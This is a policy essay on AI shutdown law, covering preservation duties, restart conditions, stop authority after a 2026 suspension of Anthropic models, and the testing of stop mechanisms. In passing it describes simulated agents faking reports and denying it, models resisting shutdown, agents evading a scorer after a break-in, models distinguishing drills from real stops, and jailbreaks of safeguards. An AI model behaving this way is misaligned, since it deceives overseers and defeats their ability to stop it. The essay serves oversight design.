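The AI Kill Switch Act's duty to preserve weights and telemetry is meant to help people "actually learn from failures", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Weights alone do not show what an agent did, and "telemetry" is vague. A fuller list would include:

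- the exact weights, with the instructions, settings and program versions needed to run the model as it ran before
- logs of its outputs and tool use, and of who ordered the stop and when
- a record of every task, showing whether it was finished, cancelled or still open
- a list of the credentials it held and when each stopped working, without the secret keys themselves

An abrupt stop may erase an agent's working memory before a company acts on the bill's duty to preserve. The operator should therefore copy records continuously to a store that the agent cannot change. In one simulation Perez describes, financial agents facing dismissal faked profit reports, overwrote the raw data and then denied doing so.

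A requirement to preserve a halted model and its logs can conflict with demands to delete them. A regulator may want the model destroyed because the company built it unlawfully. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models it had developed with customers' photos. People may also ask a company to erase their personal data from its logs. EU data-protection law lets the company refuse if EU or member-state law obliges it to keep the data, but an American preservation order does not qualify. The company might still be able to rely on a separate exception for legal claims.

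The third demand is safety, because stored weights can be stolen or run again, and a dangerous model remains a hazard as long as a copy exists. Deleting every copy immediately would remove that hazard, but it would also prevent investigators from reproducing the fault and make a mistaken shutdown permanent, even if the company later won a court challenge to the order.

The best compromise is for the company to delete its working copies and keep one encrypted copy offline, with the key divided between itself and an outside custodian. Investigators could run that copy only in isolation. The company could immediately delete personal data that the investigation did not need. When the investigation and any appeals ended, the authority would have to decide whether to release the copy or have it destroyed. The federal bill sets no end date for preservation, so a company might have to guard a dangerous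 file indefinitely.

### The return of the 737 MAX

After a shutdown order is lifted, restarting the system should require a separate decision, just as a machine must be started separately after its emergency stop is reset. Aviation has a well-developed version of this rule.

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people (FlightGlobal, 2020). On 13 March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft but let those already in the air continue to their next planned landing. The grounding lasted 20 months. The FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020) records that the agency approved Boeing's instructions for modifying the aircraft on 17 November 2020. The next day it set minimum pilot training, issued a directive listing the required corrections, and lifted the grounding order.

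Lifting the grounding replaced the general ban with a condition that each aircraft had to meet before flying again. According to the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020), the directive required "corrective action before further flight", so each existing American aircraft stayed on the ground until its operator had done the work. AirlineRatings' *US regulator lifts grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* lists the requirements as new software, changes to separate some of the wiring, pilot training, and preparation of aircraft that had been in storage.

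Perez points out that the grounding order set no return date and did not require the accident investigation to finish first. Both choices were sensible, because a fixed date encourages waiting rather than repair, and a full investigation can continue long after engineers have found and removed the hazard. The FAA's role in checking the repair was more controversial. Flying (2020) reported that victims' families and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader criticised the agency's review and its alleged close ties with Boeing.

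AI systems differ from aircraft in ways that matter for a restart. Retraining a model to remove one fault can change its behaviour elsewhere, so the corrected model is partly a new system. OSHA's rule for chemical plants offers a precedent by requiring the employer, after a significant modification, to confirm before start-up that the equipment matches its design, the procedures are adequate and the staff have been trained. An AI company could also avoid the restart conditions by retiring the halted model and releasing a similar one under another name, which an aircraft manufacturer could not do within months.

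### Questions for a restart clause

1. Which systems must stay off? The bar should cover copies, fine-tuned versions and any successor likely to have the same fault.

2. What must the company correct? The order should identify the hazard and leave the company free to propose the repair.

3. What evidence is enough, and who checks it? The tests should use the exact version that will restart, and someone other than the developer should review the results.

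4. What if nobody has found the cause? The clause could allow limited operation under controls that would contain the fault if it recurred, or no operation at all for the most dangerous systems.

5. Who authorises the restart? A company could decide for itself after a precautionary stop, but after a public order the authority should decide, within a set period and with reasons. The clause must specify what happens if the authority does not answer.

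6. In what order do things come back? Monitoring and the stop controls should come first, then the model, and the agent's credentials last. Access can widen in stages, as it did for Anthropic's models.

7. What happens to unfinished tasks? An agent that resumes an old plan after three days may reorder goods that staff have already bought, so a person or a conventional program should check saved tasks against current records.

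8. How long must the fallback stay ready? Customers will need it if the restart fails, so it should remain available until the restored system has run without the fault for a stated period.

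## Who may order a stop, and on what evidence

In June 2026 the US government used export-control law, which was not written to stop dangerous AI, to force Anthropic to withdraw two models already in use. The case shows what can go wrong when officials have the power to stop a system but no legal standard for using that power.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The government learned of the researchers' report.

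Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes what happened on Friday 12 June. An official said the administration had tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

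Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the requirement applied "until further notice" and that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The legal ground was an unacceptable risk of "military-intelligence" use. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that the letter did not mention cybersecurity, although the dispute was about cybersecurity. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users.

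Anthropic complied but objected the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the evidence as a verbal account of one narrow "jailbreak", a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic argued that the vulnerabilities it exposed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It also argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases of advanced models. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

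The government's account came mainly from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it also tested other laboratories' models, and the government disclosed no specific finding that contradicted it. Anthropic has the better evidence on the narrow question of whether this jailbreak added a new danger.

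Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations on 26 June, after concluding that appropriate safeguards were in place. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

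### A power without a standard

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) finds the legal basis plausible. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public rulemaking. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but this was the first time anyone had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

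How well export law fits depends on what counts as the export. Model weights are the clearest case, but Anthropic's weights never left its servers, so a control on them would mainly have affected its foreign employees. Dangerous outputs arguably count as controlled technical information. Ordinary remote use of a model is the most doubtful case. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to foreign remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if the law already covered such access.

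Rozenshtein objects mainly that the government acted through a "standardless export letter" on contested facts. There was no published test of how dangerous a jailbreak had to be before the government would act, so Anthropic could not have checked its model against one before release. He wants Congress to set standards and a defined process.

Four House members from both parties raised similar concerns in twelve questions to the Commerce Department (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked for the factual basis of the decision, whether the department had judged other models by the same standard, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when to restore access. One of them, Ted Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs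 the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that proposals for AI kill switches leave it "dangerously unclear" who triggers the switch, what it shuts off, and when that is justified. The June order did poorly on all three. One cabinet secretary decided by letter. He restricted foreign access, but in practice this shut off both models for everyone. His stated ground was military intelligence, while the argument behind the scenes was about a jailbreak. If the order had named the jailbreak as the hazard, Anthropic could have offered a narrower remedy, such as having Fable 5 refuse all requests to find flaws in code until the new classifier was ready.

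The strongest argument for defining the power to order a stop loosely is speed. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the White House needs to be able to demand that a model go offline if it has a good reason, and that it should get some deference when it claims an emergency. He holds this view even though he thinks there was no real jailbreak. Officials may have evidence they cannot share in an afternoon. That is a good argument for deference on the first day, but a much weaker one in the third week, when they have had time to test the model and explain their decision.

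### How other laws grade the power to stop

Older safety laws deal with this by varying who decides, how quickly, and for how long. Perez collects several examples.

| Situation | Who can order the stop | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent danger in an American workplace | A court, when the Secretary of Labor asks; an inspector can only warn the employer and staff | A judge decides first |
| Pollution emergency under the Clean Air Act | The environmental regulator, where a lawsuit is impracticable | The order lasts at most 60 days |
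| Unsafe type of aircraft | The FAA, the aviation regulator | Courts can review the order afterwards |
| Hazardous industrial site in the EU | The national authority, which must act | Safety measures must be "seriously deficient" |
| Deepwater drilling after the 2010 blowout | The Interior Department | A six-month limit, and later a court injunction |

Requiring a court order first gives the company the best protection, but it is too slow for an agent that is attacking other firms' servers. A power like the FAA's to ground aircraft would be fast enough. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the second crash, on preliminary evidence, before anyone had established the cause. But it was the last of the world's main aviation regulators to act. China had grounded the aircraft two days earlier and Europe one day earlier. A regulator that can act immediately may still hesitate, particularly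 if it approved the product.

The drilling moratorium shows the opposite danger. A federal judge blocked it as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the Interior Department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The ruling achieved little, because the department withdrew the moratorium and issued a second one to the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed the finding because the injunction covered only the first moratorium. A shutdown law should therefore treat a replacement order on the same facts as a continuation of the old one, so that officials cannot escape a court ruling or restart a time limit by reissuing the order.

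The 737 MAX order also covered a whole class without a finding about each aircraft, but those aircraft shared the software that had contributed to both crashes, whereas the rigs shared only a kind of work. An order covering every copy of one faulty model resembles the grounding, while an order covering all advanced models because one of them failed resembles the moratorium, unless there is evidence of a common fault. The June order was too narrow, since it covered only one company's models although, in Anthropic's tests, its competitors' models could do the same thing. Officials could avoid both mistakes by stating which feature makes a system dangerous and covering the systems that have it.

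The evidence required can also rise with the length of the stop. Suppose officials fear an attack that would do $6 billion of damage, and suspending a model would certainly prevent it but cost the model's customers $20 million a day. A three-day stop would cost $60 million, so it is worth ordering if the chance of an attack is above 1%. A 30-day stop would cost $600 million, so the chance must be above 10%. A rule requiring proof that an attack is more likely than not would forbid both stops at those probabilities.

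This favours a short first order on reasonable suspicion and a higher standard for renewing it. Perez similarly proposes that each order give reasons, name the activity to be stopped, and expire after a short period unless the authority makes a fresh case. The AI Kill Switch Act offers companies a quick appeal but sets no expiry date for an order, so a company that lost its appeal could remain shut down indefinitely on the original evidence.

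### Choosing a trigger

The wording of a shutdown law's trigger determines which mistakes the law will lead to. Most existing laws and proposals use one of four kinds of trigger, or a combination.

| Trigger | False alarm it invites | Case it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harm already done | A serious accident whose cause the company has already fixed | A dangerous system that has not hurt anyone yet |
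| Imminent danger | A frightening demonstration that turns out to be routine | An assistant that drifts from its task in small, harmless-looking steps |
| Failure to obey a stop | A software bug that delays a shutdown | A harmful system that nobody has told to stop |
| Measured capability | A powerful model with good safeguards | A weaker model with access to a power grid |

**Harm already done** is the easiest ground for a stop to prove and the hardest for officials to abuse, but relying on it delays the stop. One of the incidents in the AI Kill Switch Act has a threshold of ten deaths, so the authority can't act under that heading until the tenth. An agent that can do great damage in an hour may cross the threshold too late for a stop to help.

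Korea's standard for an emergency shutdown is imminent danger. That lets officials act in time, but "imminent" could mean minutes or months. A workable definition would be that serious harm is likely before the authority could finish its ordinary procedure. If a normal hearing takes three weeks, harm expected next week is imminent, but harm expected next year is not. This definition wouldn't cover gradual drift in a system's behavior, where no single step looks urgent. A regulator could catch that only by reviewing the system's conduct over months.

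**Failure to obey a stop** seems like the clearest warning sign, and inspectors could often establish it from logs. But ordinary agent software often lets an action finish after reporting that the agent has stopped, and a literal trigger would also count these bugs. A better trigger would require either evidence of interference with the stop, or that the system is still acting after its time limit has expired and an independent stop has also failed. Such cases seem to be rare so far. Among 1,213 incidents, Perez found two in which a system resisted being stopped: a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and xAI's Grok chatbot, which in 2025 kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Both may have had ordinary explanations.

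**Measured capability** was closest to the real issue in June. It is the only one of the four that can justify stopping a system before anything has gone wrong, but it depends on tests that are sometimes wrong. Suppose two of fifty new models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of the others. On average, it will flag about two dangerous models and five safe ones. A flag is therefore a good reason to run a second test or restrict a function for a few days, but a poor reason for an indefinite shutdown.

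After the June suspension, Anthropic proposed scoring a jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic is drafting the scheme with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would give officials and companies a common vocabulary, which they lacked in June. Anthropic says the Amazon jailbreak would score very low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same.

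That criterion is also the scheme's weak point. If the baseline is what other models can already do, it rises every time a company releases a more dangerous model, and a very harmful jailbreak could score low because several competitors' models have the same problem. A statute should therefore include some absolute limits, for example on practical help with disabling a power grid, that apply no matter how many other models can provide the same help.

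### Who has the evidence

The developer usually knows most about what its model can do, but it also loses most from a shutdown. Perez notes that many existing triggers are "self-judging", meaning that the regulated firm decides whether they have occurred. In the forty instruments he surveyed, he found only two risk-based triggers that did not depend on the regulated firm, one in Korea and one in Vietnam's transitional rules.

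Reporting duties could help, but only if the recipient can act on the report. California's SB 53 requires a large developer that discovers an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, as does New York's RAISE Act from January 2027. Neither law specifies what the authority should do next or gives it power to stop the model.

Businesses that use AI may notice a failure before the developer does. The EU AI Act requires a business that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider first and the authorities afterwards. Perez would have the business inform both at the same time, which would stop the provider from controlling the first account of what went wrong. He would also require the authority to open an evaluation when a business presents credible evidence, and to give a reasoned decision within a fixed period.

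The developer's own staff could also recommend or order a stop. California's rule for oil refineries requires employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, and to let the qualified operator in charge order one. An AI company could divide authority the same way. A junior engineer who saw an agent probing another firm's network could require the operator on duty to decide whether to stop it, but could not single-handedly take down a service used by millions of people. The rule would work only if the company protected employees whose warnings turned out to be wrong.

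Evidence also has to reach someone who can interpret it. At a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, alarms sounded in the control room as pressure rose, but the staff attributed them to a familiar problem with condensed water. Four workers died. An AI system may also interfere with the evidence. Anthropic warns in its safety policy that AI systems might one day do much of the research behind its risk assessments and might have "strong capabilities for deception". It responds by demanding very high standards of evidence, which Perez rightly calls a poor response to a system that can tamper with the evidence. An authority would need direct access to logs that the model cannot change, and its own experts to read them.

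### Attacks on the stop channel and abuse of it

Triton, the malware found in a Saudi petrochemical plant, directly attacked a stop function. Someone who controls such a function can use it to cause a needless shutdown or disable it before a real emergency. Disabling it may be worse, because nobody notices until the function is needed.

The Washington Examiner op-ed against the AI Kill Switch Act opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. The op-ed treats such scenarios as science fiction and a bad basis for policy. If the scenario were real, though, it would only be a reason to keep the switch outside the AI's control.

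Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that Lieu cites the White House's recent restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI in support of the bill. This is his best argument, because the government has already shown that it can take a model offline. Rejecting the bill would leave that power in place, with officials using laws written for other purposes. The op-ed's concern about security is still a good reason to protect the channel carefully.

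At a minimum, stop orders should be authenticated. Perez would have the recipient verify who sent an order and whether that person has authority to require the particular measure. Anthropic says it first heard the 90-minute deadline in a phone call in June, and an impostor could make such a call. The law could require officials to confirm each order through a second channel agreed in advance, with the deadline running from the confirmation.

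Requiring two people to approve an order makes false orders less likely and rarely blocks a real one, provided enough people are eligible to approve it. Suppose that five officials can approve a stop, that each is reachable 90% of the time, and that an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over any one official's account. If one approval is enough, the attacker has a 4.9% chance of being able to issue a false order. If the law requires two, that chance falls to 0.1%, and at least two officials are still reachable 99.95% of the time. The calculation assumes that taking over one account doesn't make it easier to take over another. One breach of the department's network could expose all five, so the officials should approve orders on separate devices.

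None of this helps if real officials misuse a valid order. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports officials' complaints that Anthropic had failed to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was in a separate dispute with Anthropic, celebrated the order. Because the government never published its technical reasons, outsiders couldn't rule out that the suspension was a punishment, though this evidence doesn't prove that it was.

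Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the executive order's process for sharing models before release. That process is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. If the bureau uses export letters against companies that decline to take part, the process becomes compulsory without a vote in Congress. A stop statute could prevent this by limiting orders to the listed dangers and barring orders based on a company's refusal to join a voluntary scheme. Foreign customers also have reason to care. Politico cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology.

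Safeguards against misuse can also go too far. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared pranksters. It put up prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled the rider. British railways kept their passenger alarms despite frequent abuse; one operator counted 219 malicious activations in 2018. The railways fine people who misuse the alarm, which alerts the driver instead of stopping the train when it is between stations. AI systems could follow the same pattern. Perez proposes that anyone present should be able to stop a physical machine run by an agent, such as an overheating oven, without a password. For a model that serves millions of people, a member of the public should be able to raise an alarm, but a trained person should decide whether to stop the model.

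### What the incident record shows

Giving someone the authority to order a stop helps only if a lack of authority prevents stops. Perez's incident study is the main attempt to measure this. His cases come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately coded each case for whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether anything could have stopped it. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental. He resolved disagreements between the models with rules he had fixed beforehand and his own review of difficult cases.

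The system was stopped in only 241 of the 1,213 remaining incidents. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 of these, agencies or governments ordered a stop in 58, courts ordered one in 41, and platforms or cloud firms cut the system off in 34. A built-in technical cut-off, the closest thing to a kill switch, stopped the system in only 32.

Nothing stopped the other 972 cases, or about 80%. In 340 of those, someone could have used an existing stop and did not. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible but something was missing, which Perez classed as legal authority in 506 cases and technical means in 126. One of his examples of a legal gap is COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending. Researchers documented its errors and racial skew, but no institution had the job of suspending it. A fatal crash in 2016 illustrates the technical gap, since the Tesla on Autopilot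 had no system that could recognise the white trailer in front of it.

The balance reverses for more autonomous systems:

| Kind of system | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing |
|---|---|---|
| Produces outputs but does not act by itself | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Acts over several steps with little supervision | 5 | 30 |

The overall legal share depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez told both models to classify harms from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps, reasoning that victims mainly lacked a right to have the content removed. One could equally attribute these harms to platforms' lack of a reliable way to screen such content, which would make them technical gaps. Perez partly tested the rule's effect by reclassifying the 78 cases where it had settled a disagreement, which lowered the legal share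 from 80% to as little as 68%. But both models cited the rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases, and counting all of those as technical would reduce the legal share to 41%.

The two models agreed in only 60% of incidents on whether a stop was feasible. When Perez re-examined 24 mostly difficult cases on which they had agreed, he changed the judgement in five. The database also contains only reported incidents, and a successful stop is less likely to make the news. The true share of AI failures that go unstopped is therefore probably lower than 80%.

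The reversal for autonomous systems is plausible, but it rests on 35 cases. Of the 30 that lacked technical means, 15 involved vehicles and eight involved robots. Only six involved software agents, far too few to show what usually goes wrong with them.

Perez's data include 120 incidents with highly autonomous systems, and nothing stopped 82 of them. In 35 of those 82, either the authority or the means to stop the system was missing. In the other 47, a stop was available but unused, though some of these cases are borderline because his rules put many disputed cases in that group. Even so, his totals suggest, though he does not emphasise it, that a law supplying only new powers and switches might have changed nothing in more than half of the unstopped cases. The law would also need to make a particular person responsible for deciding whether to stop the system, and set a deadline for that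 decision.

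## Testing and proving that the stop works

Someone with clear authority to stop an AI system still needs a mechanism that works. Emergency stops sit idle for long periods, so a fault can stay hidden until the stop is needed. Engineers who build shutdown systems for chemical plants and machines estimate this danger with a simple formula and reduce it with regular tests. The formula is a useful start for AI, but it leaves out the faults that software is most likely to have.

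### How engineers grade a safety function

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. The level of a rarely needed safety function depends on its probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails when needed. ISO 13849, a standard for machine controls, has performance levels from a to e, which depend on dangerous failures per hour. The limits below come from The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), an industry group's guide, and Siemens' *Introduction and Terminology for Functional Safety of Machines and Systems* (2021).

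| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Performance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.000001 to 0.00001 | b or c |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | d |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | e |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | Not used for machines | None |

The two scales can give the same equipment different grades. A component with 0.000002 dangerous failures per hour reaches only level 1 on the hourly scale, but it can reach level 2 or 3 on the per-demand scale if its owner tests it often enough. A law that required "safety integrity level 2" would therefore have to specify the scale.

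Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) limits the per-demand method to functions that are needed no more than once a year and no more than twice as often as they are tested. An emergency shutdown of a whole AI service should qualify, but a tool that pauses individual agents every day does not, even though each pause also tests it.

### The proof-test formula

Some faults in a safety system are obvious at once. If a shutdown valve closes by mistake, the plant stops and somebody repairs the valve. But a valve that is stuck open looks normal until an emergency. A proof test is a periodic test meant to reveal such hidden faults so that staff can repair them before the system is needed.

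Let λ be the rate at which hidden dangerous faults arise, per hour, and T the number of hours between tests. Right after a successful test, the chance that a hidden fault is present is close to zero. After t hours it is about λ × t, and just before the next test it is about λ × T. Because the chance rises in nearly a straight line, its average over the whole interval is half the final value:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ × T ÷ 2

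HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* gives the same formula. The formula assumes that repairs take little time compared with the interval between tests, and it works only when the result is small.

For a stop mechanism with 0.000002 hidden dangerous failures per hour:

- Yearly tests give 0.000002 × 8,760 ÷ 2 = 0.00876, or about one failure in 114 demands. That falls in safety integrity level 2.
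- Monthly tests give 0.000002 × 730 ÷ 2 = 0.00073, or about one failure in 1,370 demands. That falls in level 3.

The failure rate in this example is realistic for hardware. The worked example from The 61508 Association uses 0.0000021 per hour for a shutdown valve with its actuator and solenoid. But the arithmetic alone is not enough to claim a level, because the standards also require measures against design faults, which the formula does not count.

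### Tests that miss part of the system

The formula assumes that each test finds every hidden fault, but real tests often miss some. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* lists several reasons. Testing some components would destroy them, and others can't be tested in the usual way while the plant is running. A test may expose workers to other hazards. Some faults can't be tested for directly, and sometimes the test method is too weak to find a fault.

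All of these have counterparts in AI. An operator can't practise deleting the only copy of a record, and shutting down a hospital's AI system to test the switch could endanger patients. The natural response is to test the easy parts often and the whole system rarely.

HSE calculates the effect of partial testing on a valve that develops 0.016 dangerous faults a year. If the plant tests the valve only when it shuts down every four years, the average probability of failure is 0.032. If staff also move the valve partway every three months, which reveals a stuck valve or a faulty solenoid, the probability falls to 0.015. Testing the same parts every hour would barely lower it further, because the faults that the partial test can't find could still go undetected for up to four years, and they alone contribute 0.014.

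An AI company could check every hour that it can halt its inference servers and still not know whether a customer's credentials would stop working. A statute that required only "regular testing" would encourage this kind of partial testing, since the easiest part to test is usually the part the company controls itself.

### What the formula misses for AI

Hardware wears out at unpredictable moments, so a constant failure rate describes it fairly well. But a software fault can affect every shutdown from the first one on. For example, if an engineer forgets to disable automatic failover, the agent will restart each time. Testing more often doesn't reduce that risk unless the test includes the failover. HSE figures reproduced in InstMC (2018) suggest that such faults matter even in industrial plants. The primary cause of the incidents HSE analysed lay in the control system's specification in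 44% of cases and in later modifications in another 20%.

Modifications are a bigger problem for AI because companies update their systems often. Suppose each update has a one-in-1,000 chance of breaking the stop, and a company updates its system every day but tests the stop once a month. On average, it has made about 15 updates since the last test, so the chance that the stop is broken is about 0.015. That is about twenty times the 0.00073 the formula gave for monthly tests of hardware, and it lowers the stop from level 3 to level 1. For AI, a law that sets the test interval in days should therefore also require a test after each change.

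A shared fault can also disable several stop points at once. In an example from The 61508 Association, either of two valves can shut off the flow. With yearly tests, one valve alone would fail on about 0.9% of demands. If the valves failed independently, both would fail on about 0.01%. The guide assumes that a tenth of their faults affect both valves, which raises the figure to about 0.1%. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from these shared faults, so a third valve of the same kind would barely reduce it.

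Suppose an operator can halt an agent at three stop points, each failing once in 100 attempts. If the failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a million attempts. But if staff reach all three through the same login service, and that service is down one time in 500, the operator will be unable to stop the agent at least once in 500 attempts. The stop points should therefore share as little as possible. The operator could revoke credentials through one company's service and cut off computing through another's, with separate staff accounts for each. The tests should include stopping the agent while the usual login service is offline.

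### What 299 successful stops prove

Nobody has a reliable failure rate for AI shutdowns, so a developer could stop the system many times and count the failures. If the stop fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of 299 successes is 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 4.95%. So if the stop works 299 times out of 299, the developer can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. With 298 successes, the chance is still just above 5%, which is too high for that claim.

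Supporting a stricter claim, such as a failure rate below 0.1%, would take 2,995 tests without a failure. That many tests would be feasible for a program that starts and stops in seconds on a test server, but not for a drill that involves a cloud firm, a bank and a hospital.

The number of failures the test allows also matters. A stop that fails on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials, so a good mechanism would often fail a test that allows no failures. Allowing one failure in 473 trials gives the same 95% confidence, and the good mechanism then passes about 92% of the time.

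Whoever sets the test must also prevent the developer from repeating it until the stop passes. A stop with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-trial test once. If the developer quietly runs the whole test ten times, the chance of at least one pass is about 40%. The rule should require the developer to register the test in advance and report every trial.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Tests of Anthropic's monitoring system, reported by Axios, show why this is a strong assumption. Researchers ran 40 simulated attacks ten times each. The monitor missed half of the attacks every time and reliably caught only eight. In 299 trials of one of those eight, it might have had a perfect record. The tests measured detection of misbehaviour rather than shutdown, but a shutdown mechanism could have the same weakness. It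 might stop an idle agent every time but fail whenever a sub-agent is running at another company. The 299 trials therefore need to vary the tasks, the load, the tools and where the agent runs, in roughly the proportions of real use.

The results of the 299 trials also apply only to the version the developer tested. If someone adds a new kind of credential the following week, the trials won't show whether the stop will revoke it.

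### Systems that may behave differently when tested

Unlike a valve, an AI model might be able to tell a test from an emergency, and some models have resisted shutdown in experiments. Perez recounts that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July also tried to evade the automated scorer that graded them. This shows that agents can react to how people test them, which makes a clean record in shutdown drills less reassuring. It isn't evidence that those agents would have behaved well in a drill and badly in a real shutdown.

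Suppose a model never resists a stop it recognises as a drill, but defeats one in ten of the stops it believes are real. If it recognises nine out of ten drills, the stop will fail in only 1% of drills. A series of drills could then support an estimated failure rate of about 1% when the true rate in emergencies was 10%.

Staff can make drills harder to recognise by starting them at irregular times, on live systems, through the same channel as a real order, and without notifying the model. But a capable model may still recognise some drills, and nobody can be sure how many.

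It is better to test the stop against an agent that is trying to defeat it. Testers can instruct a model to keep working after a shutdown, give it the same tools and credentials as the real agent, and see whether any of its actions still take effect. If the stop works, it matters much less whether the ordinary model would have cooperated. Axios reports a comparable exercise in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which have since been patched.

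The attacker in such a test might be less capable than the model that someone later needs to stop, so testers should repeat the exercise with each new generation of models. The test can also go wrong, as the July break-in did, so testers need a separate containment system in case the stop being tested fails.

### Testing duties already in law

Financial traders, chemical plants and nuclear reactors already have duties to test a shutdown, with very different degrees of precision.

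| Field | What the operator tests | How often | What counts as passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic trading in the EU | The ability to cancel orders and shut down trading software | Yearly | The controls withstand twice the recent peak load, and the shutdown does not disrupt the market |
| Hazardous chemical plants in the US | Emergency shutdown systems | As manufacturers and good engineering practice recommend | The equipment stays within limits in the plant's own safety information |
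| Boiling-water reactors in the US | The control rods that stop the nuclear reaction | Monthly for movement, and every 200 days of full operation for speed in a sample | Each rod meets time limits at several positions, with a set number of slow rods allowed |

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that use automated trading software to be able to cancel immediately any or all of their unexecuted orders, at every trading venue they use. The regulation calls this "kill functionality". Firms must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. Cancelling orders does not stop the software from sending more, so another article requires firms to be able to shut down the software "without creating disorderly trading conditions". An AI law could copy this combination, which covers both the program and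 the actions it has already started.

Each year the firm must assess itself, write a validation report and correct any deficiencies. As part of this, it must test its systems and controls, including the kill functionality, with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. It must do this away from the live market. It must also test its shutdown and recovery plans every year, and periodically check that the right staff can reach one another outside trading hours.

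The doubled load is the most useful part for AI, since a misbehaving agent may be sending far more requests than usual. The regulation's weaknesses are that it doesn't specify how many seconds "immediately" allows and that it lets the firm largely judge its own results. The firm's risk managers write the report, its internal auditors review it if the firm has any, and its senior managers approve it. The self-assessment template from AFM, the Dutch markets regulator, has an entry for kill functionality, which at least prevents a firm from overlooking it.

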